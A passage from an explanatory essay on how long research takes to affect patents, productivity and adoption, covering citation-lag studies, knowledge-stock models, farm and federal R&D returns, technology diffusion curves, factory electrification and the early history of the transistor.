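There is some sign of longer delays elsewhere, though it is hard to interpret. In *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, Arts and Melluso found that 7.7 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2023 cited papers that were ten years old on average, compared with six years in Ahmadpoor and Jones's study. Arts and Melluso's data end eight years later, which would fit a lengthening delay. But they also counted references in the body of the patent and used a different database of papers, and either change could have raised the average.

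### Time before the paper

All these delays start once the research is finished, so they leave out the time between funding and publication. In *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending*, the economist David Popp (2016) compared government spending on alternative energy with the number of papers that followed. An extra million dollars led to one or two additional papers, but publication could come up to ten years after the first funding.

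A government that wants to know when its money will show results also has to count the time from grant to paper. As a rough illustration, a grant in 2000 might lead to a paper in 2006, a patent application in 2012 and a product some years after that. Mansfield's method would start at about 2006, and a citation study would measure the six years between the paper and the patent application.

### What a citation leaves out

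The references in a patent serve to mark out what the inventor can legally claim, not to record where the idea came from. Arts and Melluso collect several surveys of inventors. Inventors reported that between 50 and 70 per cent of the papers their patents cited had not been important to the invention. Between 30 and 65 per cent of the patents whose inventors said they had relied on scientific research cited no paper.

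Arts and Melluso also looked at cases where an inventor almost certainly knew the paper, for example because the inventor had helped to write it. Even then, the patent cited the paper only 26 to 56 per cent of the time. Patents were more likely to cite recent papers than older ones, so missing citations shorten the measured delay.

To find links to science that citations miss, researchers searched the full text of a set of patents for terms that had first appeared in a scientific paper. "Epidermal growth factor", for example, dates from a 1967 paper by the biochemist Stanley Cohen and a colleague, and it now appears in more than 23,000 patents. Only 22 per cent of the patents cited a paper, but 96 per cent contained at least one such term. The terms were on average 46 years old.

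The 46-year figure is probably too high. A patent that mentions polyethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical, does not necessarily depend on the paper that first used the name. Terms also stay in use once they are introduced, so their average age rises as the vocabulary grows. The ten-year and 46-year figures describe the same patents, and the age of the science that inventors needed is probably somewhere between the two.

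Of the terms that appeared in both papers and patents, 43 per cent appeared in a patent first, so their delay from paper to patent was negative. For example, the biotechnology company Immunex applied for a patent on interleukin-7, an immune-system protein, in 1988, and 997 papers later used the term.

A chain of citations is weaker evidence of influence than a single citation. In one survey of about 380 American inventors, roughly half of the citations from one patent to another did not reflect any real influence. If the same were true of all citations, and those without influence fell at random, all three citations in a chain of three would reflect influence only one time in eight. Many chains may connect the same paper to a patent, so some of those chains could still reflect real influence. Even so, the 80 per cent of papers that Ahmadpoor and Jones linked to a patent is best read as the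 share that could have contributed something.

Other science reaches industry without being cited in a patent. Martin and Tang list seven ways in which research benefits the economy, and one of them is the supply of trained graduates. A chemist who learns a technique during a doctorate and uses it at work for thirty years may never need to cite the paper it came from. Mansfield's survey also left this out, because he asked about findings and not about the people who brought them. Citation studies also miss the many new products that manufacturers never patent.

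Most patents never lead to a sale. A paper counts towards the 80 per cent if it has a link to even one patent, including a patent for a device that no firm ever built.

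## Estimates of when research raises productivity

Some economists look for the effect of research in productivity figures instead of patents. A new idea changes those figures only once firms use it on a large scale. These economists compare past research with later productivity to find the delay that best fits the data.

### Fitting the weights

The calculation starts with a knowledge stock, the weighted sum of past research. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, set out the usual version in two equations, which in simpler notation are:

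K(t) = w₀·R(t) + w₁·R(t−1) + w₂·R(t−2) + …

TFP(t) = b × K(t)^β

R(t) is research in year t, usually measured as spending after inflation. Each w is the weight given to research of a particular age, K is the research stock and TFP is total factor productivity. The exponent β measures how strongly the stock affects productivity. If β is 0.2, doubling the stock raises productivity by about 15 per cent. Here the stock determines the level of productivity, whereas the weighted sum in the earlier example of doubled discovery determined its growth.

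Government research spending usually changes little from one year to the next, so the data cannot show whether spending in 1960 or 1961 raised productivity in 1980. The economist Zvi Griliches advised researchers in 1979 to choose beforehand the general shape of the weights given to past years' spending, which he called "a moderation of our demands on the data". They can then try several curves of that shape, use each to add up past spending into a research stock, and keep the curve whose stock follows productivity most closely.

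Suppose a country spends 10 units a decade on research until 1960 and 20 a decade afterwards. One economist guesses that research has its whole effect in the decade after the spending. Another guesses that the effect is split evenly over the next two decades.

| Decade | Research | Stock if the whole effect comes in the next decade | Stock if the effect is split over two decades | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
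| 1950s | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1960s | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1970s | 20 | 20 | 15 | 108 |
| 1980s | 20 | 20 | 20 | 115 |

The split stock matches productivity when β is 0.2. The other stock is the same in the 1970s and the 1980s, so it cannot explain why productivity kept rising, whatever the value of β.

If research had instead doubled every decade, the split stock would always have been three-quarters of the other, and both would have followed productivity equally well. Steady growth therefore makes it impossible to tell the two guesses apart, and the useful evidence about the delay comes from periods when the growth rate of research changed.

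### Academic papers and American factories

Counts of academic papers measure discovery more directly than spending does. In *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (1990), the economist James Adams used these counts to build knowledge stocks, which he compared with the productivity of American manufacturing industries from 1949 to 1983. He found that academic science affected an industry's productivity roughly 20 years after it appeared, and academic technology roughly 10 years after.

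Science that reached an industry through other industries took roughly 30 years to raise that industry's productivity. A finding in chemistry, for example, might help a plastics maker first and a carmaker only after the better plastic goes on sale.

These delays are much longer than the six or so years between a paper and a patent application that cites it. Both are measured from publication, so the difference of about 14 years suggests roughly how long firms take to develop an invention, sell it and spread it through an industry. The estimate is rough because the two measurements cover different papers and periods.

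Adams concluded from these delays that basic research should shrink relative to development when real interest rates rise. A rise from 3 to 6 per cent cuts today's value of a dollar due in 20 years by 44 per cent, but that of a dollar due in five years by only 13 per cent.

Thirty-five years of productivity data is a short record for measuring delays of 20 or 30 years. The pace of science may have changed only once or twice in the relevant period, and something else could have slowed industry when the effects of a slowdown in science were expected.

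### A century of farm spending

Agricultural economists have longer records, because figures for American public spending on farm research go back to 1890. *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research* (Alston, Andersen and colleagues, 2010) compares this spending with farm productivity in 48 states from 1949 to 2002. American farms produced 2.6 times as much in 2002 as in 1949, with slightly fewer inputs. The spending figures also include extension, the public service that advises farmers on new methods.

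One state's research can help another, particularly if both produce the same things. Alston and colleagues therefore gave each state a second stock, built from federal research and the research of the other 47 states. They counted another state's research more heavily the more closely the two states' mixes of farm products matched. Dairy research in New York, for instance, counted for more in Minnesota than research on oranges would.

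One study allowed research to affect productivity for up to 50 years and tried 64 curves for the weights. The best fit gave research of age k a weight proportional to (k+1)⁹ × 0.7ᵏ. The ninth power makes the weight rise until year 24, after which the repeated multiplication by 0.7 brings it down. Less than a tenth of the total weight falls in the first 15 years. Several curves fit the data almost equally well, so the data are better evidence for a delay of some decades than for a peak at exactly 24 years.

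A typical crop variety shows why a long delay is plausible. Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008), in *Research Lags Revisited*, estimate that breeders need five to ten years to cross plants, run field trials and multiply the seed. Farmers often take another five to ten years to adopt the variety, and its benefits peak 15 to 25 years after the work began. The benefits then fade as pests adapt and better varieties appear.

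Studies of research in other industries usually assume much shorter delays. Most commonly, they assume that research has its greatest effect in the year a firm pays for it, then loses 15 per cent of its remaining effect every year. Less than half is left after five years and less than a fifth after ten. Alston and Pardey cite a review of 1,464 estimates of the return on industrial research, of which 88 per cent allowed no time between the spending and its first effect. Because the short delays in these studies are assumed, they are not evidence that industry uses research quickly.

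Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, tested the rival curves on American farm data. They rejected the curves common in studies of industry and economic growth, and preferred a 50-year curve of the same family as before. But Alston and Pardey describe earlier results from this project that are less decisive. In those results, the curve that starts at its peak gave plausible-looking results, even though no wheat variety improves harvests in the year a breeder starts work on it. The best curve was almost identical to a 35-year curve that other economists had used, rather than to the one that peaks at year 24.

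The choice of curve also affects the estimated return. If the curve is too short, gains from older research are attributed to recent research. Most published estimates for farm research lie between 20 and 80 per cent a year. Alston and colleagues argue that even 50 per cent is impossible over such long periods. If the roughly $4 billion that American governments spent on farm research in 2005 grew at 50 per cent a year for 35 years, it would be worth more than 100 times the projected output of the American economy in 2040. Their own estimate is about 10 per cent a year, if farmers and consumers reinvest their gains at 3 per cent. Even so, a dollar of state research produced about $32 in benefits for the country.

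Farm research and farm productivity both rose for most of the century, so they would match well even if neither affected the other. Alston and colleagues repeated the estimate using year-to-year changes, which removes the trend, and got similar curves in most cases. They also tested whether the two series return to a stable relationship after drifting apart, as they should if research drives productivity. They found such a relationship in most versions of the test, but not in a few.

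These tests suggest that the resemblance is not due to chance, but they are less useful for ruling out other causes that rose at the same time. For example, Alston and colleagues had no long records of private or foreign research, which they think may account for as much as half of the benefits.

### Changes in the federal research budget

Sudden changes in research funding are better evidence than a trend, provided the state of the economy did not cause them. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens looked for such changes in the budgets of the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, which together account for about 90 per cent of US federal research spending.

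Fieldhouse and Mertens identified all 257 cases from 1947 to 2019 in which Congress raised an agency's research funds by at least 5 per cent in a single year, or cut them by at least 2.5 per cent, after inflation. They then read budget documents, presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each change had happened. They set aside 46 that were responses to the economy, such as the extra health research in the 2009 stimulus package. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as landing on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

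For each remaining change, they followed productivity for the next 15 years. They controlled for earlier productivity, earlier research and share prices in innovative industries, since a government might fund a field that was about to succeed anyway. Clancy gives the example of Sputnik, the first satellite, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. Its launch in 1957 showed American politicians that the United States was behind, but also that spaceflight was possible. If money tends to go where progress is already likely, the estimates overstate the effect of research in general.

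In the main result, business productivity hardly changes for several years after a rise in civilian research funding big enough to add 1 per cent to the government's stock of research. The gain becomes statistically clear after about eight years and reaches about 0.2 per cent by year 15. The estimates end there, so they show roughly when the effect starts but not when it peaks or ends.

Other measures moved in a plausible order. The number of researchers and the number of new books on technology rose three to eight years after the funding change. An index of valuable patents was higher from year 7 to year 13. New doctorates in science and engineering increased after seven or eight years. Fieldhouse and Mertens note in *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains* that this is about as long as a professor needs to win a grant, recruit a student and see the student through to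 a degree.

Part of the eight-year delay is the time needed to spend the money. After Congress voted for more civilian research, spending barely changed for about a year and a half and peaked after about six years. The delay from the research itself to higher productivity must be shorter than the delay from the vote.

Fieldhouse and Mertens's eight years is also not directly comparable with Adams's 20 or the 24 in farming, because it is the time to the first clear sign of an effect, whereas the farm figure is the age at which research has its greatest effect. Farm research still looks slower, since a 15-year window would miss more than nine-tenths of the effect on the curve that peaks at year 24.

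The result depends heavily on the space race. NASA received the largest share of the extra money, and its budget had some of the biggest swings. Without NASA, the estimated gain is about the same size and arrives somewhat sooner, but it is much less certain. Leaving out the years around 1960 also weakens the result. Clancy points out that a study of one country over about 70 years has few observations.

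### Defence research

Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting gain in business productivity from defence research within 15 years, though there was some sign of a rise between years 2 and 8. The estimates were very uncertain, ranging from a modest loss to a gain larger than the one for civilian research, so the result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence of no effect.

Secrecy is one possible reason, because rivals and civilian firms cannot copy secret research. Defence money goes mostly to product development, while civilian money leans more towards basic research. Military work may also take more than 15 years to reach civilian firms. Enrico Moretti and colleagues, whose study Clancy summarises, did find an effect in a group of rich countries, where a permanent 1 per cent rise in an industry's defence research went with a rise of about 0.08 per cent in productivity. Clancy suggests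 that this estimate may include some of the effect of civilian research, since countries tend to raise both kinds together. The Project Hindsight team believed that most of the military advances it studied had found other uses, which fits a positive effect, but it did not estimate the value of those uses.

### Returns of 140 to 210 per cent

To estimate the return, Fieldhouse and Mertens first subtracted the likely effect of roads, schools and other public works, which also expanded after civilian research funding rose. They then estimated that a 1 per cent increase in the government's stock of research raises output by about 0.11 per cent (β). The stock is worth about 6 per cent of national output, so that increase costs 0.06 per cent of output, and each extra dollar in the stock raises yearly output by about $1.80. Their methods give a range of $1.40 to $2.10, which they express as a return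 of 140 to 210 per cent. These returns are before depreciation, which they assume to be about 16 per cent a year.

That figure and the 10 per cent for farm research measure different things. The farm figure is the yearly growth rate of an investment over decades, while the other is the extra output in a single year from a stock that the government has to keep paying to maintain. When Fieldhouse and Mertens count that upkeep and discount future gains at 7 per cent, their central estimate is about $7 of output per dollar.

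The estimate of β rises to 0.18 if no loss is assumed, and falls to 0.09 if the assumed rate of loss is double the official rate. It also depends on the assumption that productivity moves with the stock in the same quarter. The evidence offered for this is that the two rise and level off together after a funding change. If research keeps raising productivity for decades, as it seems to in farming, a 15-year window is too short to test this assumption fully.

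On these estimates, civilian government research accounts for about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War. The estimate in an earlier version of the study was a quarter. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) also project that productivity would be 0.2 to 0.4 per cent higher after seven years or more if Congress funded all the research it authorised in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act.

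### Firms near government research

Data on individual firms give an economist thousands of productivity series, rather than the single series for a country. Dyèvre (2023), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, matched 9,961 listed American firms to 3.1 million patents between 1950 and 2020 and measured how much each firm's patents overlapped with those of each federal agency. A solar panel maker's patents, for example, would overlap more with the Energy Department's in years when the department was patenting solar technology.

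Dyèvre used two methods to estimate the effect of research on productivity. The first uses changes in an agency's budget that have nothing to do with the firms studied, such as those caused by a war, the space race or the 1973 oil shock. Firms whose technologies are close to the agency's should gain most when its budget grows. The second uses the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others and that firms have little control over who examines an application. Firms near technologies that happened to get lenient examiners had more patented research around them.

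In the June 2024 version of Dyèvre's paper, a 1 per cent fall in the public research relevant to a firm lowers its productivity growth by 0.03 to 0.08 per cent. Public research has two to three times the effect of private research by other firms, and smaller firms gain the most from it. Dyèvre calculates that the decline in public research explains about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth since 1950. Fieldhouse and Mertens, using a very different method, put the share at a fifth to a quarter.

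The size of the effect is unsettled. In Dyèvre's January 2024 version it was 0.17 per cent, at least twice the later figure. The sample also covers only publicly listed firms, which are much larger than most firms.

Dyèvre's study is less informative about timing. According to Clancy, its main estimates measure productivity five years after the change in research. An effect at five years shows that some research raises productivity within that time, but not when the gains begin or how long they last. This is compatible with the eight years that Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate, because they count from a vote in Congress until the gain appears in the whole economy.

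### Working backwards from productivity to discovery

All these estimates measure the effect of research on productivity. Judging current science from output means inferring research from productivity, which is harder. On the farm curve, research from the past few years has almost no weight, so this year's productivity gives almost no information about it.

Another problem is that spending figures measure research inputs rather than discoveries. Economists usually keep the weights the same for the whole period, which assumes that a dollar always buys the same amount of useful knowledge. If science became half as productive, such a model could not represent the change, and the lost gains would appear as a smaller β or an unexplained productivity slowdown.

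Depreciation also makes productivity growth a poor guide to the pace of discovery. Knowledge loses value as pests adapt or better products replace old ones. Alston and Pardey point out that if research continues at a constant rate, new knowledge eventually only replaces what is lost. Productivity then stops growing, although scientists are discovering as much as before.

Nicholas Bloom and his three co-authors took the fall in progress per researcher as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find. Alston and Pardey dispute this. In the usual model, steady productivity growth requires research to keep growing, so progress per researcher must fall even if each dollar adds as much to the knowledge stock as before. By Alston and Pardey's measure, American research effort grew about 17-fold between 1935 and 2015, so progress per researcher would have fallen 17-fold if productivity had grown at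 a constant rate.

This is a good objection to reading the ratio as a measure of researchers' ability, but not a full answer to Bloom and his co-authors. With β at 0.2, each further 1 per cent of productivity takes about 5 per cent more knowledge, which someone could reasonably describe as ideas getting harder to find. The disagreement is partly about whether an "idea" means a fixed addition to knowledge or a fixed percentage gain in productivity, which cannot be determined from output figures.

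Even a large change in research is hard to see in output. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 10 per cent increase in the government's stock of civilian and military research, built entirely by civilian spending, would raise productivity by about 2 per cent over 15 years, or 0.13 percentage points a year. Average productivity growth rose by more than that between two recent periods, from 0.98 per cent a year in 1970–89 to 1.15 per cent in 1990–2009. Fieldhouse and Mertens could find the effect because they knew when Congress had changed the budgets.

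## From first sale to widespread use

A product usually affects productivity years after its first sale, because it must first spread among users. Some of the best records of this spread are for American corn.

### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

Breeders make hybrid corn by fertilising plants with their own pollen for several generations, which produces weak but uniform lines, and then crossing unrelated lines. The best crosses yield more than ordinary corn. G. H. Shull proposed this method in 1908, but the seed was too expensive to sell until Donald Jones suggested, in 1918, crossing two of these crosses. The 25-year delay that Battelle reports for hybrid corn ends in 1933, when farmers could first buy experiment-station hybrids in commercial quantities.

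Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, his doctoral thesis, studied what happened next. For each state and year, he had the share of corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed. In Iowa it rose from 6 per cent in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940. Almost everywhere the share climbed slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, which gives an S-shaped graph. He fitted each state's figures with the logistic curve:

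P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share of land converted by year t, with t counted from 1940. K is the ceiling, the share at which the spread stops. The number b sets the speed, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. Each year's growth is roughly b × P × (K − P)/K, so it depends on both the land already converted and the land still to be converted. Growth is therefore fastest when P is half of K.

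For Iowa, K is 1, b is 1.02 and a is about 2.23. In 1935, t is −5, so a + bt is −2.87 and P is 5 per cent, close to the actual 6. In 1940, t is 0 and P is 90 per cent, which matches the recorded figure. The table shows the first crop year in which the fitted curves for Iowa and Georgia each pass a given level.

| | Iowa | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (K) | 100% | 80% |
| Speed (b) | 1.02 | 0.50 |
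| Passes a tenth of its ceiling | 1936 | 1948 |
| Passes 20% of corn land | 1937 | 1951 |
| Passes 50% of corn land | 1938 | 1954 |
| Passes 90% of corn land | 1940 | never |

The definition of widespread use hardly matters for hybrid corn in Iowa, where use rose from 20 to 90 per cent in only three years. It matters a lot in Georgia, where Griliches's ceiling is below 90 per cent, so use would never reach that threshold.

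Griliches treated the curve as a summary of the data, only a little more sophisticated than an average. He estimated each ceiling, K, by trying values on graph paper until the points fell on a straight line. This works only once the spread has begun to slow, because while P is still small, the formula is almost the same as K × e^a × e^(bt). A high ceiling with a late start fits these early points as well as a low ceiling with an early start, so early sales are a poor guide to how far a product will spread.

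### Seed companies and farmers

Georgia's farmers started planting hybrid corn 12 years after Iowa's, mostly because they had no suitable seed. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each climate, and satisfactory ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the areas that grew the most corn. Griliches therefore separated the delay in supplying a usable product from the delay in accepting it, two delays that a national adoption figure combines.

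Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, looked at profit to explain how fast farmers accepted hybrid seed. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn in most places, so the gain in bushels was larger on good land than on poor land. Farmers switched fastest where yields were high and each farm grew a lot of corn. They were cautious, and almost nobody planted a whole crop of hybrids the first time they tried them.

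Sociologists had attributed early or late adoption to education, personality and social standing. Griliches found that measures of living standards did not help explain the differences between states. But he admitted that poor corn and poor people so often occurred together that it was hard to tell their effects apart.

### When technologies reach each country

Few countries recorded what share of possible users had a telephone or shipped goods by rail, but many recorded amounts, such as the number of telegrams sent or the tonnage of steamships. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used such amounts for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

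The amount of a technology in use does not follow Griliches's logistic curve, because people go on buying more of a product after nearly everyone has one. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the logistic shape disappears once the data include how intensively people use a technology. Comin and Hobijn therefore needed another way to date a technology's arrival.

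They treated each technology as a series of versions, such as successive designs of steamship. When a country has only a few versions in use, each new one makes a large difference. Later additions matter less, so growth is rapid after the technology arrives and then slows. In simplified form:

log of amount in use = constant + income terms + g × t + c × ln(t − T)

T is the year the technology arrived, g is a steady trend and c is a fixed multiplier. The delay is T minus the year of invention. If c is 1, the last term adds about 20 per cent a year to use five years after arrival, and about 2 per cent a year after fifty. A country where growth is still slowing sharply must therefore have received the technology recently. The constant accounts for differences in the level of use, so the method does not count a country as late merely because it has few ships.

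Comin and Hobijn (2008, working version) use steam and motor ships as an example. They estimated g and c from American data, which they trusted most, and applied those values to every country. This gave arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Measured from an American steamboat patent of 1788, the delays are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. The curve fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of the country's merchant fleet.

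In the working version, the average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival is 47 years, and the median is 35. Comin and Hobijn kept about two-thirds of their estimates. They dropped most of the others because these placed a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. This happened where records were noisy, started late or covered a civil war.

The 45-year figure is the average time from a technology's invention to its estimated arrival in a country, across rich and poor countries. It does not measure how long the technology took to reach most people there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates arrival from extent of use by estimating how late a country's usage curve starts and how low it runs. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a 2026 update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, does the same for 31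 technologies in 139 countries. It estimates an average delay of 41 years. After a technology arrived, developing countries used it about 53 per cent as intensively as rich ones.

### From laboratory to a fifth of the market

Gross, Hanna and colleagues, in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take* (2018), timed 13 successful products, from solar panels to cash machines, to inform climate policy, which depends on how soon new technologies can cut emissions. They dated invention to the first laboratory test of a prototype. They dated a consumer good's arrival on the market to when people could first buy it, and a power station technology's to when its first commercial unit supplied the grid. They counted a product as in widespread use once the number in use first passed 20 per cent of its peak, or of the latest figure if the number was still growing. For power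 stations, they applied this threshold to capacity instead of the number in use.

| Product and market | Invention | On the market | Widespread use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-screen (LCD) television, world | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machine, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| Video recorder, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
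| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The median for all 13 products was 32 years. Development before reaching the market and deployment afterwards each had a median of 18 years, but the split varied widely between products. Video recorders took 19 years to develop and eight to spread, whereas cars took 23 and 46.

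The result for cars surprised Gross and colleagues, because Americans adopted cars early in the twentieth century. The date is late because widespread use is defined as 20 per cent of peak ownership. American households had 258 million vehicles in 2014, so the threshold was about 52 million, which they passed in 1954 with 53 million. Growth in population and income kept raising the peak long after cars had become common. If Americans owned twice as many cars in 2050, the date of widespread use would move later still. Griliches's measure did not have this problem, because it was a share of corn land, which cannot exceed 100 per cent.

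For products that are still spreading, the definition understates the delay because their peak is not yet known. Gross and colleagues put the delay for LED lights at 24 years, but in 2016 LEDs were only 0.6 per cent of the bulbs in British homes and had not reached widespread use.

Much of the science also came before the start dates. Physicists had established the photovoltaic effect, which solar cells use, by the late 1870s. Counting from then would make solar power's delay about 130 years.

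### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David studied the electrification of American factories, where buying the new equipment was not the main difficulty. New York's first commercial power station opened in 1882, but according to David's 1990 paper on the dynamo and the computer, electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the power driving factory machinery in 1899. They did not provide half until about 1920.

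A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long shafts fixed to the ceilings. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners built upwards to keep the shafts short, and the buildings had to be strong enough to support them. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors used them to turn the old shafts, which saved some fuel but left the factory otherwise unchanged.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own electric motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one section for repairs without stopping the rest. These changes required a new factory, and an owner with a sound old one had little reason to abandon it. Industries that were already expanding and building new plants tended to change first.

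In the 1920s, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 5 per cent a year, after hardly growing in the previous decade. David calculated that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration. Other causes may also have contributed, such as the rise in wages after immigration fell, which gave owners another reason to reorganise their factories.

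The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a line repeated in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a web guide to David's paper. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David answered with the history of electrification. In his view, the computers of the 1980s were at about the stage that electric motors had reached in 1900, and firms had not yet reorganised around them.

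Later figures partly support David. American output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995, then by nearly 3 per cent a year until about 2004. But growth then fell back to roughly its old rate, and part of the increase had come from the computer industry itself.

Economists had offered three explanations of Solow's puzzle: faulty measurement, exaggerated hopes for computers, and the time firms need to learn and reorganise. David argued that we should expect all three together while an economy changes over to a general purpose technology. His argument is plausible but hard to test, because twenty years of weak productivity growth would fit it as well as a surge would. Electrification is also only one precedent, and the next technology may not take as long.

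### Why people wait

Cost slowed the adoption of the car, which took a much larger share of a buyer's income than any other consumer product that Gross and colleagues studied. Fink and colleagues point out that drivers also needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops. They list access to finance and the need for new skills as other factors in adoption. A farmer could learn to use hybrid corn with little more than a trial on part of a field, whereas a factory owner had to find people who could plan a new kind of building.

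Existing equipment slows adoption even when the new product is better. A power station lasts for decades, and its owner can keep running it for the cost of fuel and repairs, while the income from a new one must also cover construction. Gross and colleagues found a median of 43 years from invention to widespread use for four ways of generating electricity, and 27 years for the nine other products. They did not establish why electricity generation took longer, but thought long-lived plant was a likely reason.

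Standards and regulation can delay a technology's spread or suddenly speed it up. European rules restricted the burning of gas in power stations from 1975 to 1990. Efficient gas turbines were already on sale abroad, and after the rules changed and Britain opened its electricity market, they reached a fifth of their eventual British capacity in five years. They reached that level 46 years after their invention in 1949.

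Economists cannot tell from an S-shaped curve alone which of these causes was at work, because different models produce the same curve. In one family of models, people adopt a product when they hear about it from others, so it spreads like an epidemic. In another, everyone knows about the product, but firms differ in size and skill, and each buys when it becomes worthwhile. Economists need other evidence, such as Griliches's figures on yields, to choose between them.

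### Is adoption speeding up?

Comin and Hobijn found that, on average, a technology invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years faster after its invention. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in their sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so digital technology cannot have started it. Comin and Hobijn noted that the trend cannot continue forever.

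Truncated data exaggerate the trend toward shorter delays for the newest technologies. Comin and Hobijn's data ended in 2003, and they dated the internet from 1983. They included only countries with more than ten years of figures on a technology, and the technology had to arrive before those figures began. The longest delay they could measure for the internet was therefore about ten years.

The same problem affects the update by Fink and colleagues, who found an average delay of two years for 4G mobile networks. They dated 4G from its commercial launch in 2009, and their records begin in 2012, so a country with 2012 figures could show a delay of at most three years. The records also count people within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

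Electric cars, by contrast, have an average delay of 37 years, counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype, which puts their arrival in 2010, the year their records begin. Counting from commercial launch, as for 4G, would give a very different figure, but it is unclear which launch to use, since firms were already selling electric cars in the 1890s.

Technologies from the middle of the twentieth century are better evidence because their records are long enough to show long delays. Fink and colleagues estimate an average of 51 years for the telephone, 49 for electricity and 39 for the car, all invented in the 1870s and 1880s. For oxygen steelmaking and kidney transplants, both from the early 1950s, the average is 14 years. The delay probably did shorten, but perhaps by less than it appears, because the average leaves out countries that never made steel this way. The solar cell, also from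 the 1950s, took 56 years.

Much of the improvement comes from poorer countries catching up. Fink and colleagues estimate that for each year later that a technology was invented, the delay falls by about 1.2 per cent in developing countries and 0.7 per cent in rich ones. At those rates, it halves in 57 years in developing countries and in about a century in rich ones. Newer technologies arrived sooner, but among those invented before 1990, the gap in intensity of use between rich and developing countries was wider for the newer ones. It narrowed only with mobile networks.

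The mix of products has also changed. Science News' *What made the last century's great innovations possible*, by the journalist Jon Gertner, contrasts software, which can reach a huge audience almost instantly, with energy, which needs large connected systems and durable infrastructure. A list of recent technologies contains more phones and online services than a list from 1880, so its average delay would be shorter even if nobody built power stations any faster. Gross and colleagues found that newer products had generally spread sooner, but thought 13 cases were too few to confirm a trend.

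Products that replace an existing one also tend to spread faster. Flat-screen televisions took 20 years to go from invention to widespread use. The older kind took 44, because it had to wait for broadcasters to start up and for people to get used to watching. New software, including AI models, runs on phones and computers that people already own. Firms take longer to reorganise around a new tool. Fink and colleagues estimate that personal computers arrived an average of 14 years after 1973, or in 1987, the year of Solow's remark. American productivity growth did not pick up until eight years later.

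## How long computing advances took, and how they are dated

Several of the best-known advances in computing took thirty years or more to reach ordinary users, despite the field's reputation for moving quickly. The records are unusually good because laboratories kept notebooks and museums have collected the machines, but historians still give several dates for almost every step.

### The transistor

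A transistor uses a small electrical signal to control a larger current, so it can amplify sound in a radio or act as a switch in a computer. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed the first patent for one in Canada in October 1925, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Julius Lilienfeld patents the transistor*, and filed in the United States a year later. He proposed using an electric field to control the current through copper sulfide, a *semiconductor*, which conducts electricity less well than a metal. Oskar Heil, a German engineer working in Cambridge, filed for a similar device in 1934. The Computer History Museum's *1926* reports that no surviving record proves that either man built a working device. In 1938 two physicists in Göttingen got a crystal with three electrodes to amplify, but only signals of about one cycle per second.

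The transistor that reached the market came from Bell Laboratories, which belonged to the American telephone company. Nelson's *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962) reconstructed the work from laboratory records and interviews. In 1946 a group that included William Shockley began to study semiconductors, partly in the hope of making an amplifier. Shockley's early design resembled Lilienfeld's, and it produced about a thousandth of the effect his theory predicted. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface caused the shortfall. In late 1947, while testing such ideas, Bardeen and Walter Brattain placed two contacts close together on a germanium crystal and found that connecting one circuit increased the current in the other. The device amplified by a mechanism nobody had planned. Shockley used the explanation of that mechanism to design a sturdier version, the junction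 transistor, and Bell had a reliable one by 1951.

The date of the discovery is less clear. In 1931 the physicist A. H. Wilson published a model of semiconductors that contained most of the theory the transistor needed. But the transistor depends on the scarcer of the two kinds of charge carrier in a semiconductor crystal, which physicists neglected until the 1947 experiment showed that it mattered. The delay before a working transistor was 16 years if counted from Wilson's model, and zero if counted from the experiment, because the discovery and the invention were then the same event.

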